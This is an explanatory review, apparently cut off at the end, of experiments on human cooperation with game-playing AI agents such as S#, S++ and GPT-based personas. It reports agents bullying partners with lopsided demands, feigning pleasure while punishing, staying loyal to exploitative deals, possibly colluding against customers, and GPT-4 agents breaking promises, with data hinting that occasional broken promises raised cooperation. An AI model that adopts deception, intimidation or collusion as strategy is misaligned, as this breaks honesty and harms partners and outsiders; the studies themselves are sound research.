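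Promises in a Prisoner's Dilemma are not obviously credible, since even a player who intends to defect wants the partner to cooperate. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a reliable record can make cheap talk credible, but participants had no such record to judge by in the first game. Most still cooperated from the start. They may have trusted GPT-5.2's stated rule or felt bound by what they had said themselves. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. Giving people the rule in writing, without any conversation, would help.

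Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further chats added so little because GPT-5.2 rarely disrupted cooperation. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, whose design they adopted, in which pairs of people cooperated 79% of the time with one chat and 90% with chat before every round. But those players saw their partner's move correctly only 90% of the time, so they had more misunderstandings to clear up. The lack of a further gain with GPT-5.2 could therefore be due to the accurate information as much as to the AI's steady play. A group of human pairs with one chat and accurate information would help to settle this, but the new experiment did not include one.

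A single exchange may not be enough with a partner that changes its plans. S# usually begins by demanding more than an equal share and settles for less if its partner resists, so an agreement made before the first round could soon be out of date. A single exchange may also be too little in games where players have more to agree on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "let's both choose A" covers everything, but in the Alternator Game the players have to decide who gets the 100 first and then keep switching. GPT-4 failed to take turns even when it could predict its partner's next move, so a language model might agree to such a plan and still not follow it.

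## Honesty and loyalty: in what sense the algorithms are moral

S# seldom agrees to a plan without following it, because one expert supplies both its messages and its moves. Crandall's case for describing the program in moral terms starts there. As he put it to BYU News, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- S# keeps its word.
- It does not abandon cooperation once cooperation has begun.
- Both traits raise its payoffs.
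- Therefore the algorithm "is learning that moral characteristics are good".

The conclusion goes further than the premises, since a program can have a trait and benefit from it without having learned it. Crandall says that S# is programmed not to lie but learns to maintain cooperation, so even by his account it learns loyalty but not honesty.

### Where the two traits come from

Crandall and colleagues wanted S#'s messages to match its actions. S# cannot announce one move while planning another, so it never tests whether lying would get better results.

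S# does not always carry out what it proposes. The researchers say only that it "typically" does. If it switches experts partway through a plan, its earlier message turns out to be wrong. This isn't a lie in the usual sense, because the message was accurate when S# sent it.

Loyalty comes from the rule for keeping or dropping experts. Suppose S# is following a plan to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5, and its aspiration level is no higher than 3. If the partner cooperates too, S# gets 3 points a round, which is enough for it to keep the expert. The aspiration level then moves towards 3 but cannot pass it, so the next payoff of 3 is enough as well. The same holds after every later epoch, and S# goes on cooperating for as long as its partner does. (The exception is when the expert is the reinforcement learner, which can change its own moves.)

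S# never compares cooperating with betraying during this process. A program that kept looking for a higher payoff would sometimes try defecting, and EEE, which tests other experts from time to time, does something similar. Crandall and colleagues found that S#'s selection rule was better than the alternatives at the combination of reaching cooperation quickly and then maintaining it.

But the rule ignores fairness. S#'s opening demand gives it an average of 4 points a round and its partner 1.5. If the partner gives in, S# reaches its aspiration level and keeps that arrangement too. S# is therefore loyal to any deal that gives it enough points, including one that exploits its partner.

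There is good evidence that loyalty benefits players. In the final user study, many people broke off cooperation after several successful rounds, and almost all of them earned less as a result. The evidence on honesty is weaker. S# does better when it announces its plans than when it stays silent, but Oudah and colleagues didn't test a version that misstated its next move. To show that honesty itself helps, an experimenter would have to compare S# with a version that sometimes lies. The honest version would not necessarily do better, since some language-model agents have won people's cooperation despite occasionally breaking promises.

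### If people had been honest and loyal

Crandall and colleagues attribute the performance gap between pairs of S# and pairs of people to people breaking promises and abandoning cooperation. They estimate that human pairs could have done nearly as well, on average, if every player had kept promises and maintained cooperation as consistently as S#.

The researchers have stated this result with varying confidence. In the preprint, Crandall and colleagues wrote that human pairs "would" have done nearly as well. In the journal, they changed this to "could" and added the condition that all other behaviour stayed the same. In the press release, Crandall left out both "nearly" and the condition.

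The condition matters because people react to how others behave. Players who could count on each other's word might have agreed sooner than the estimate allows for, but players who had to keep every promise might have made fewer promises and so reached fewer agreements. The estimate is therefore more useful for explaining what went wrong in these games than for predicting how honest people would play. The people who broke off cooperation usually hurt themselves, so the estimate also counts some misjudgement as disloyalty.

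Crandall also told BYU News that about half of the people lied at some point. The paper says that a "sizable portion" of participants failed to keep some of their commitments, which is a milder claim, because a person can make a promise sincerely and then change their mind. One lapse in a long game is also enough to count someone as having lied at some point. Someone who makes 50 promises and has a 1.4% chance of breaking each one has about an even chance of breaking at least one. So the remark would be true of a group that kept nearly all its promises, as well as of one in which half the people lied constantly. S# might count as having lied too, since it can leave its own announcements unfulfilled when it switches experts.

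### Bullying, threats and outsiders

A reader who commented on the New Atlas article objected that S# is a "morality algorithm" only if morality is a way of calculating compromises between different value systems. The reader wrote that for people with an absolute moral code, compromise is the opposite of morality. S# does not meet this objection, because it scores every outcome in points and rules none out absolutely. The reader also felt sorry for any husband who relied on the algorithm when his wife asked how she looked, a situation in which honesty and kindness can conflict.

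S#'s early attempts at bullying are one reason to doubt that it is moral. In its defence, people also start negotiations with high demands, and S# states its demands openly. But a partner gets a fair deal from S# only by holding out for one, so the outcome depends on bargaining power. Most accounts of fairness would give more protection to a partner who can't hold out.

S# also "voices pleasure", as the researchers describe it, when it reduces its partner's payoffs during a punishment. The program has no mechanism for feeling pleasure, so its messages are honest about its plans but not about feelings. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person, and could easily have taken the gloating as real.

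Hostility is optional for S#, since its polite and factual versions did well without it. Oudah and colleagues collected ratings of partners on eight character traits, including how trustworthy, forgiving, vengeful and bullying they were. The rude version's poor ratings suggest that people judge a program's character partly by its manners. S#'s punishments are also limited, because they stop once they have cancelled the partner's gain.

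S#'s disregard for outsiders is harder to defend, since two copies could be honest and loyal to each other while colluding on prices at their customers' expense. A designer could subtract the customers' losses from S#'s payoffs, but the concern for customers would then come from the designer and not from anything S# had learned.

### Motives and reliable conduct

A more basic objection is that S# behaves well only because doing so benefits it. Immanuel Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because this is good for business. Kant thought that the shopkeeper does the right thing but that the act has no moral worth.

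S# is only partly like the shopkeeper. It reports its plans accurately even when lying would benefit it, whereas a calculating shopkeeper would cheat a customer if it were safe. Its designers are more like the shopkeeper, because they chose honesty to help the program cooperate. S# would also keep cooperating in a round known to be the last, when a calculating player would defect, because its rule for keeping an expert doesn't depend on the number of rounds left.

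S#'s loyalty is less dependable when payoffs fall, whereas people usually expect loyalty to survive at least some bad luck. Suppose S# has an aspiration level of 3 and bad luck halves the reward for mutual cooperation to 1.5. Under the 2014 version of the rule, it would have a one-in-four chance of simply keeping its expert after a two-round epoch, even though its partner had done nothing wrong.

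*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) is more favorable to learning programs. In Aristotle's ethics, people become virtuous through practice, and the paper likens this to the way a machine gets better at a task with experience. If the task is to act virtuously, a machine could perhaps acquire virtues in the same way. S#'s loyalty looks like a habit within a single game, but the algorithm starts each new game with its aspiration level at the maximum and tries again to gain an advantage over its partner. We wouldn't expect this from someone who had acquired a good character.

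Someone about to play a repeated game with S# only needs to know that it behaves reliably. To predict what it would do in a new kind of situation, one also needs to know its goal, which is a satisfactory payoff for its own side. It seems fair to call S# trustworthy about its plans, but calling it moral suggests a concern for others that it doesn't have.

### Learning agents with moral rewards

A designer can also make moral conduct the aim itself. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with pairs of Q-learners that play each other for 10,000 rounds and remember only the previous round. A selfish agent's reward is its own payoff. Five other types get their rewards from moral rules, in which r is the agent's payoff in the round and s is its partner's:

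- The utilitarian agent gets r + s, the total payoff.
- The duty-based agent gets −5 if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- The equality agent gets 1 − |r − s| / (r + s), which equals 1 when both payoffs are the same.
- The kindness agent gets 5 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, whatever its partner does.
- The mixed agent gets β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness, with kindness rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for their main results.

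The equality, kindness and mixed rules are meant to represent virtue ethics. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 2 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the partner gets 1. Apart from the duty-based rule, which depends on the previous round, the formulas give these rewards:

| Agent | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the partner cooperates | Both defect |
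|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents all get a higher reward in the current round by cooperating, whatever the partner does, so they are open to exploitation. Against a partner who always defects, they would keep cooperating and get 1 point a round while the partner got 4, whereas S# would punish that partner.

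A different flaw of the equality rule is that mutual defection scores as well as mutual cooperation. The flaw is worse in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the researchers' version of Chicken. If both players refuse to volunteer, they get only 1 point each, which is the worst outcome for both but still gets the top score for equality.

The duty-based rule does not specify how to treat a partner who has just defected, because either move then earns 0. An agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat would both have a perfect record, although only the tit-for-tat agent can defend itself.

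Tennant and colleagues warn that building one moral theory into machines, without considering how it will interact with others, could make them exploitative or defenceless. They note that in earlier studies, agents designed to be prosocial were exploited when they met other types of agent. They therefore pair every type with every other in three games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but either can play safe and catch a hare alone.

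The measures of outcome are total payoff, equality and the lower of the two players' payoffs. The utilitarian agent learns to maximise total payoff and the equality agent learns to maximise equality, so the choice of measure partly decides which theory looks best. None of the three measures or five rules counts anyone outside the game, so moral rewards of this kind do not rule out collusion either.

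In a follow-up with mixed populations, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), certain types of moral agent steered selfish agents towards more cooperation, so moral agents need not always be exploited.

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) replaces the fixed formula for virtue with several small neural networks. One network classifies the situation and passes it to one of five others, each representing a virtue, and that network chooses the action. The agent evaluates the result and decides whether to reinforce the virtue it used. The design resembles S#'s choice among experts, and it allows courage to suit one situation and generosity another. But a designer still has to define what counts as a good result.

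### Moral fine-tuning of language models

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used similar rewards to fine-tune, or further train, Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. Developers usually fine-tune models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which leaves the values the model learns implicit. A reward formula makes those values explicit, so anyone can inspect them and object.

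The prompt gave the model a payoff table and both players' previous moves, and the model chose between "action1" and "action2". The prompt never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation or defection, so that the model could not simply repeat material about the game from its training data. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the model learned in much the same way. Its opponent in the main experiments was either tit-for-tat or another language model that was learning at the same time.

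Besides selfish, duty-based and utilitarian rewards, the researchers tried a combination in which the model gets its own payoff minus a penalty, ξ, for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. The payoffs in this game are 0, 1, 3 and 4, so defecting gains 1 point in the current round whatever the partner does. If ξ is greater than 1, the penalty outweighs that gain, and the model's best move for the current round is to cooperate if the partner last cooperated and defect if the partner last defected. This strategy, tit-for-tat, gives the model a defence against defectors, which the purely utilitarian reward does not provide.

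Tennant and colleagues report that the models learned the moral strategies the rewards were designed to teach. They also trained some models on the selfish reward for the first half of training and a moral reward for the second, and found that a model could unlearn its selfish strategy. "Unlearn" here means changing its priorities rather than forgetting how to be selfish.

Certain moral strategies also carried over to several other matrix games, which are games that a table of payoffs can describe. This result is encouraging but limited, because the new games have the same form as the old one. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs someone to specify rewards for a particular environment, and few real disputes have payoffs that are already specified.

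In the training prompt, the model is also asked which action would "achieve the highest possible score in points". A model trained with a moral reward may therefore learn to give a different answer from the one requested. Against tit-for-tat, the conflict is mild because cooperation also earns the most points in the long run. Against a partner who always cooperates, a model trained with the utilitarian reward learns to turn down an extra point every round. That is desirable in a moral agent, but perhaps not in an assistant meant to follow instructions.

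Later work has tried other methods and larger models. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples instead of rewards. The examples were the calculated best choices for two kinds of player in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. One kind is purely self-interested, and the other, which economists call *homo moralis*, also gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

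*MoralReason* (2025) tests whether moral training carries over to written dilemmas outside the training set. Before training, the model leaned strongly towards virtue ethics, with a score of 0.586, compared with 0.207 each for utilitarian and duty-based ethics. Reinforcement learning shifted it clearly towards utilitarian or duty-based choices, whichever was the target. Training it on virtue ethics had little effect, which the researchers think is because the model already leaned that way. However, these were single decisions, and nobody could retaliate or break a promise. *MoralityGym* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that make a sequence of decisions, which is closer to a repeated game.

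Models can also behave differently from one game to another. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in situations where the ethical choice, such as producing goods in an environmentally friendly way, meant giving up points. Sometimes the model's survival in the game was also at stake. Every model cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game, where players contribute to a shared pot. The researchers suggest this is partly because players in a public goods game can contribute some of what they have, while players in the Prisoner's Dilemma must cooperate fully or not at all.

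## Fairness and risk in what the machine proposes

An honest program can still fail to cooperate if it keeps proposing deals that its partner won't accept. People may refuse a deal because it gives them too little, or because they would lose too much if the other side backed out. S#'s rule for choosing a plan takes neither concern into account. Whiting and colleagues ran four studies to see how this affects cooperation with people.

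### Efficient, fair and safe deals

The studies used the Block Dilemma, a version of the Block Game that people play for money. A player's three blocks form a valid set if they all have the same colour, all have the same shape, or have nothing in common. An invalid set costs the player a quarter of the sum of the amounts on its blocks.

A deal in this game is efficient if no other deal would give both players more points. It is fair if it gives both about the same number, and safe if neither player would lose much if the other broke it. The points from the 2017 version of the game show that a deal can have some of these properties without the others.

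| Plan | Average points per round | Efficient | Fair | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player collects a set worth 18 | 18, 18 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The players take turns with the squares | 25, 25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| One player always takes the squares | 40, 10 | Yes | No | No |

The last plan isn't safe because the player who gets 10 can ruin the other's set by taking one of the squares.

Taking turns is risky for whoever gives up the squares first, since that player gets 10 points instead of 18 and has to trust the partner to give way in the next round. Suppose the partner does so with probability q and otherwise takes the squares again. Over two rounds, the player who gave way first can expect 10 + 40q + 10(1 − q) = 20 + 30q points. The safe plan yields 36 points, so giving way first is better only if q is above about 53%. In a longer game the threshold is lower, because one successful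 exchange can lead to many more.

### Human pairs and pairs of S#

Whiting and colleagues first had 20 pairs of people play 15 rounds, without telling them how many to expect. Ten pairs could talk freely. The other ten had to stay silent, with blinders on the table that hid their faces from each other. People who could talk earned $1.08 a round on average, compared with $0.67 for those who couldn't. The silent pairs mostly settled on the safe plan. They seldom fought or bullied each other, and none took turns with the squares.

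Talking helped people find the better plan, agree on it and enforce it. Four pairs took turns throughout. In another pair, the player who picked first realised that going first might let him take the squares every time, and he took them for three rounds. His partner wondered aloud, in a friendly way, whether retaliation would be a good strategy, and then tried it. Neither player got a valid set in that round, and they took turns from the next round on. S# uses much the same sequence of threat, punishment and return to a fair plan.

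But talking could also spread a mistake. One player said before the first round that the best plan was to take turns with the red and blue blocks. The partner agreed without checking the sums, and they kept to this less profitable plan for the whole game.

The researchers simulated 40 games between two copies of S# with messages and 40 without. Even without messages, the copies often ended up taking turns with the squares, which no silent human pair had done. They almost never used the safe plan. However, they took longer than people to settle down, earned less in the early rounds, and more often had one player taking the squares every time.

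This pattern follows from S#'s selection rule, which excludes any plan that yields fewer points than the current aspiration level. With the points above, the level has to fall to 25 before S# can select taking turns, and to 18 before it can select the safe plan. Two copies of S# can therefore settle on taking turns before the safe plan is open to either. A cautious person may offer the safe plan from the start and find that S# keeps trying to get the squares.

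### A robot that plays S#

To see how people would deal with this, Whiting and colleagues had 45 people play against a robot that used S#. The robot had a screen for a face and a gripper for moving the blocks. The person always picked first and could speak to the robot using a list of set phrases. Depending on the condition, the robot stated its plans and what it expected of the person, expressed emotions through its face and voice, did both, or did neither.

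When the robot gave no signals, the players cooperated in about 25% of rounds, and three of 12 pairings took turns with the squares for at least two rounds in a row. Cooperation was more than twice as common in each of the other conditions. When the robot stated its plans, average earnings per round rose from $0.46 to $0.76 for people and from $0.76 to $1.04 for the robot. Emotional signals alone also increased cooperation, but the evidence that they led players to take turns with the squares was weaker.

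Most participants considered the better plan, so overlooking it was not the main reason the silent robot failed. Of the 45 participants, 36 proposed or agreed to taking turns at some point, although only 12 made it their first proposal. When the person raised this plan, 23 of 28 pairings followed it if the robot gave signals of either kind, but only three of eight did if it gave none. Either the robot or the person could be at fault. One participant tried to start taking turns while the robot was still trying to get the squares every time. Two others proposed taking turns, then refused to give up the squares when the robot's turn came.

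The robot also earned more than the people did, at $0.90 a round across all conditions compared with $0.61. It announced its plans to 22 people and told 12 of them, 32 times in all, that it should always get the squares. Only four of the 22 made the same demand of the robot.

The robot got people to cooperate by stating its plans, but they didn't get a fair share. People who heard its plans earned $0.76 a round, not much more than the $0.67 that people earned with each other in silence. People who could talk to each other earned far more, $1.08, though they could say anything they liked, not just set phrases.

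### Ten people and a disguised S#

Three things could explain why people did worse with the silent robot than with a silent person. They knew they were facing a machine, they could speak without getting an answer, and the robot played differently from a person. To separate these explanations, Whiting and colleagues repeated the silent version of the human study with ten new participants. Each sat opposite a person who secretly followed S#'s instructions about which blocks to take. The participants thought they were playing an ordinary person, so prejudice against machines could not affect how they played.

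The results looked much like those with the silent robot. People fought with the disguised S# significantly more than silent human pairs had fought (p = 0.014), and earned only about half as much. They also cooperated less, but this difference was borderline significant (p = 0.087).

This is reasonable evidence that S#'s strategy causes trouble on its own, since the partner's strategy was the only planned difference from the silent human pairs. The evidence that prejudice added nothing is much weaker, because it depends on seeing little difference between 10 people with a disguised S# and 12 with an undisguised one. If the effect of strategy on cooperation was only borderline with groups of this size, an effect of prejudice half as large would probably have gone unnoticed. The researchers say their results don't rule out a role for the partner's identity or for the difference in who could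 speak.

Whiting and colleagues suggest two ways to improve a program like S#. One is to predict how people will play and adapt to it, which in this game would mean accepting the safe plan when the players can't talk. This would avoid a lot of fighting, but the program might miss chances to do better. Accurate models of people are also hard to build for unfamiliar situations. The other way is to keep proposing the efficient plan but make it look more attractive and less risky. In the Block Dilemma, S# could do this by letting the person have the squares first and taking the initial risk itself.

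### Selfish, cooperative and fair language-model agents

S# demands a lot at first and becomes fair only when its partner resists. A program that was generous from the start might get more cooperation. Wang, Song and colleagues tested this in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), with 1,152 university students in three Chinese cities.

Each student played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner in every round. Both players got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Before choosing, each player sent two messages in their own words. Partners never met again, so nobody could punish a broken promise in a later round.

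Some students played with other students and the rest with agents based on GPT-4. The researchers gave each agent one of three personas through its prompt:

- The selfish agent was to care only about its own payoff.
- The cooperative agent was to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own.
- The fair agent was to maximise its own payoff while also caring about fairness and its partner's interests, but to put itself first.

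The "fair" agent was therefore not impartial. None of the prompts told an agent to cooperate, defect, or keep its promises.

Half the students knew whether their partners were people or machines, with 144 students for each type of partner. The table shows their results, including figures on agreements from the preprint, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024). The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference from human partners in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

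| Partner | People's cooperation compared with a human partner | Effect size | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements people broke | Agreements agents broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 75.5% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | 3.8 points lower (not significant) | −0.11 | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative agent | 16.9 points lower | −0.52 | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | 26.5 points lower | −0.97 | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

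Only the fair agents got about as much cooperation as human partners did, and that standard was low because people often betrayed each other too. Multiplying the share of rounds with an agreement by the share of agreements that people kept shows that people made and kept an agreement in about 41% of rounds with human partners, 38% with fair agents, 26% with cooperative agents and 17% with selfish ones. People broke a larger share of their agreements with fair agents than with human partners, but they reached agreements with fair agents more often.

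The result also doesn't show that fair agents do exactly as well as people, since the confidence interval runs from 13 points less cooperation with fair agents to 5 points more.

The students who knowingly played with fair agents were in Xi'an, while the other three groups in the table were in Kunming. About 68% of the students who played with fair agents were women, compared with 48% of those with human partners. The advantage of fair agents over cooperative ones could therefore partly reflect differences between the students.

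The other 576 students knew only that their partners might be people or machines. Wang and colleagues say that their key results held for this group too, but the fair agents' lead over the cooperative ones shrank to 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. The selfish agents still did significantly worse than the fair ones. The evidence that selfishness puts people off is therefore stronger than the evidence that fairness works better than kindness.

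### Occasional broken promises

The fair agents broke about one agreement in ten, and the cooperative agents broke none. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve relating each person's cooperation to the share of promises that agents broke with them. If x is that share, the curve depends on

2.87x − 9.65x² + 5.96x³.

This expression rises from zero to a peak at about x = 0.18, then falls until x is about 0.9. In other words, people cooperated most when agents occasionally broke their promises.

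The curve shows a correlation, as the researchers note, so it doesn't establish that a designer could get more cooperation by making an agent break promises. The researchers varied the agents' personas, which changed the rate of broken promises along with everything else about the agents. People at the low end of the curve had mostly met cooperative agents, and those at the high end had mostly met selfish ones. Fair agents also wrote different messages, and many of the people who met them were in a different city.

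The payoffs give people no reason to prefer a partner that sometimes breaks agreements. After an agreement with a cooperative agent, a person earns 70 points for cooperating and 80 for defecting. With a fair agent that breaks 9.6% of its agreements, the averages fall to 64 and 76, so the gain from defecting rises from 10 points to 12. If broken agreements do encourage cooperation, it must be for some reason other than the points.

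Wang and colleagues suggest strong reciprocity as an explanation. Strong reciprocators are willing to cooperate even when it leaves them worse off, but ready to stop if others don't cooperate. Fair agents behaved more like this than the other two kinds did, and people may have responded to them as they would to a person. Human judges who read the agents' reasoning thought fair agents broke agreements mainly to avoid a risk or an unequal result. The risk was real, since people broke more than half of their agreements with fair agents.

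An experimenter could test whether the broken promises themselves matter by giving every agent the same persona and messages, then having each one break a fixed share of its agreements, chosen at random.

### Why unconditional kindness invites exploitation

The students exploited the cooperative agents even though they trusted them. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated these agents at 2.4 for trustworthiness, compared with 1.5 for fair agents and −0.6 for human partners. They rated the cooperative agents lower for intelligence, at −0.1, compared with 0.5 for fair agents and 0.6 for people. Students who thought their agents were intelligent tended to cooperate more, while trust made no clear difference. Among those who played with cooperative agents, some expected people to return the kindness and others expected them to take advantage of it.

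In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player can safely profit by defecting against a partner who is sure to cooperate. Guilt can deter a player from doing this to another person, even with no risk of retaliation. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found that guilt had less effect when the partner was an AI.

One experiment used a trust game. The first player could end the game at once, leaving both with 30 points, or trust the second player to decide. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. When a human first player had trusted them, 75% of second players chose the equal split, compared with 34% when the first player was an AI. Yet people had expected the AI to trust them about as often as a person would (83% and 79%).

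The researchers used the Stag Hunt to test whether people simply wanted to beat a machine. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns less than they would by cooperating, but more than the partner does. People cooperated with the AI 80% of the time and with other people 86% of the time, and the difference was not significant. Since people didn't give up points to beat the AI, they seem to have exploited it in the other games to earn more points.

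In another game, the first player could risk relying on the second player's kindness and, if they received it, choose whether to repay it. Among first players who were treated kindly, 43% repaid a person and 22% repaid an AI. People who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a person. Each group had only about 50 people. The philosopher Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, warned in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot for selfish ends if they realise it is "cooperative no matter what".

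This doesn't seem to be true everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), 600 people in Japan played the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma under the same instructions. They cooperated with AI as much as with people, and felt much the same about exploiting either. Wang and colleagues' results from China show that Asian and Western countries don't generally differ in this way.

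A generous partner may also be harder to take advantage of when people can't identify it. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had groups of three people and one program contribute to a shared pot for ten rounds. Depending on the group, the program contributed everything, nothing, or the average contribution from the previous round. The participants saw only the group's total, and the program's strategy made little difference to what they contributed.

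### Retaliation and talk

GPT-5.2 also cooperated readily, but people who could chat with it usually cooperated in return. An obvious explanation is that GPT-5.2 could retaliate, because its partners played several rounds with it, whereas Wang and colleagues' students never met the same partner twice. The payoffs don't explain the difference, since GPT-5.2's partners had a stronger temptation to defect in any single round. Betraying a cooperative partner gained them just over half of what mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection, compared with a third for the students.

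Three of the experiments can be combined to compare the effects of talk and retaliation. For the students in Wang and colleagues' study, the table includes only cooperation that followed an agreement.

| | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| Partner cannot retaliate | 36% with an AI (Karpus and colleagues) | 26% with cooperative agents, 38% with fair ones (Wang and colleagues) |
| Partner can retaliate | 49% with GPT-5.2 (Anwar and Georgalos) | 84% to 85% with GPT-5.2 (Anwar and Georgalos) |

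Cooperation was high only when people could talk to a partner that could also retaliate. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 much less when they couldn't chat with it, and talking to the friendly, cooperative agents was not enough either. A likely reason is that retaliation deters people only if they know about it in advance, and GPT-5.2 usually told them the rule it would follow.

The studies of S# support the same conclusion. The silent robot in the Block Dilemma could punish people, but without an explanation the punishments often led to more fighting. EEE had a different problem: people exploited it because it could talk but didn't retaliate reliably.

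The comparison in the table is rough because the experiments used different models, payoffs and participants. GPT-5.2's partners could also chat for minutes, while the students sent only two messages per round. Talk probably helps cooperation somewhat even when nobody can retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos cite Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, who found that communication increases cooperation with language models in one-off games.

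Punishment can also work better alongside rewards. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated game in which they contributed to a shared pot. Either rewards or punishments from other players increased cooperation with partners people thought were machines. But people still cooperated less with these partners than with those they thought were human, unless the game allowed both rewards and punishments.

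A mathematical model suggests that refusing bad deals can do more for fairness than offering good ones. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models populations where successful behaviour spreads and where some programs make offers while others receive them. When success had only a weak influence on which behaviour spread, a single program that received offers could make a fully fair population possible, while about 14 programs that made offers led only to a partly fair one. The model had no human participants, so it can't show how people would react to a refusal.

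A direct test of whether retaliation sustains cooperation would use the same repeated game and chat as Anwar and Georgalos, but with a version of GPT-5.2 that cooperated whatever its partner did. If people still cooperated about 85% of the time, retaliation would matter less than it seems to. If they gradually began to defect as they discovered that the model didn't retaliate, their cooperation would have depended on the threat of retaliation.

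## How people treat a partner they know to be a machine

People often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, even when it makes the same moves as a human partner. Researchers call this the machine penalty. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurrent finding, although AI has no consistent effect on cooperation across the research as a whole. The penalty also appears outside games. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers at junctions deny autonomous vehicles the right of way more often than they deny it to human drivers. The philosopher Ophelia Deroy told LMU that autonomous cars will create traffic jams of their own if nobody lets them in.

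At least three things could cause the penalty. People may expect a machine to be less cooperative, and defect to protect themselves. They may care less about how many points a machine gets, even if they expect it to cooperate. Or they may feel less guilty about defecting against it.

Some games help to separate these causes. The second player in a trust game already knows that the first has cooperated, so low expectations can't explain a selfish choice. In a game where two players gain only by making the same choice, neither can exploit the other, so a lack of guilt can't explain a failure to match. Indifference to the machine's payoff and a lack of guilt are harder to tell apart, because both make exploitation easier. An experimenter can give the machine's earnings to a real person so that players have a reason to care about its payoff, but people may still find it easier to disappoint someone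 they deal with only through a machine.

### The disclosure experiment of 2019

Machines usually differ from people in how they play as well as in what they are. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the two by misinforming roughly half of its participants about whether their partner was a person or a machine. The researchers recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either another participant or the algorithm S++.

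Participants cooperated 46% of the time with S++ and 41% of the time with other people, averaged over what the researchers had told them about their partner. Believing that the partner was a machine lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. The last column of the table shows what these figures imply if that drop was the same for both kinds of partner.

| Actual partner | What participants believed | Participants | Implied cooperation |
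|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | Human | 160 | About 51% |
| Human | Human | 170 | About 46% |
| S++ | Machine | 188 | About 41% |
| Human | Machine | 180 | About 36% |

S++ got more cooperation than a person did when its partners thought it was human, but less when they knew it was a machine. People falsely labelled as machines also got less cooperation, which shows that the partners' belief mattered and not just the way S++ played.

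Cooperation between people declined over the game, while cooperation with S++ held steady. By the last rounds, an S++ known to be a machine did about as well as a partner known to be human, mainly because the human pairs had got worse.

In round 1, labeling the partner as a human or a machine made no statistically significant difference to cooperation. In rounds 2 and 3, people cooperated more with a supposed human, whatever the partner had done before. This is a little surprising if people cooperate less with machines because they have low expectations of them, since expectations should matter most before the partner has made any moves. People may instead have interpreted the same moves less charitably when they thought a machine had made them. But the experiment could have missed a small difference in round 1, so it doesn't rule out low expectations.

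The penalty did not fade significantly over the 50 rounds. "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice," said Talal Rahwan, a senior author of the study, in Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*.

The researchers also told a further 190 participants, who knew they were playing with a bot, that data suggested people do better if they treat the bot as a human. These participants behaved essentially the same as those given no advice. The advice may have been too vague to help, because it didn't explain how S++ would respond to cooperation or defection.

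The advice was plausible, since people who cooperated more with S++ also earned more (a correlation of 0.58). The correlation doesn't prove that cooperating raised their earnings, because people find it easier to cooperate when their partner is already cooperating.

### How S++ lowered its aspirations

The penalty also affected how S++ played. In this study, the algorithm's aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell as people defected.

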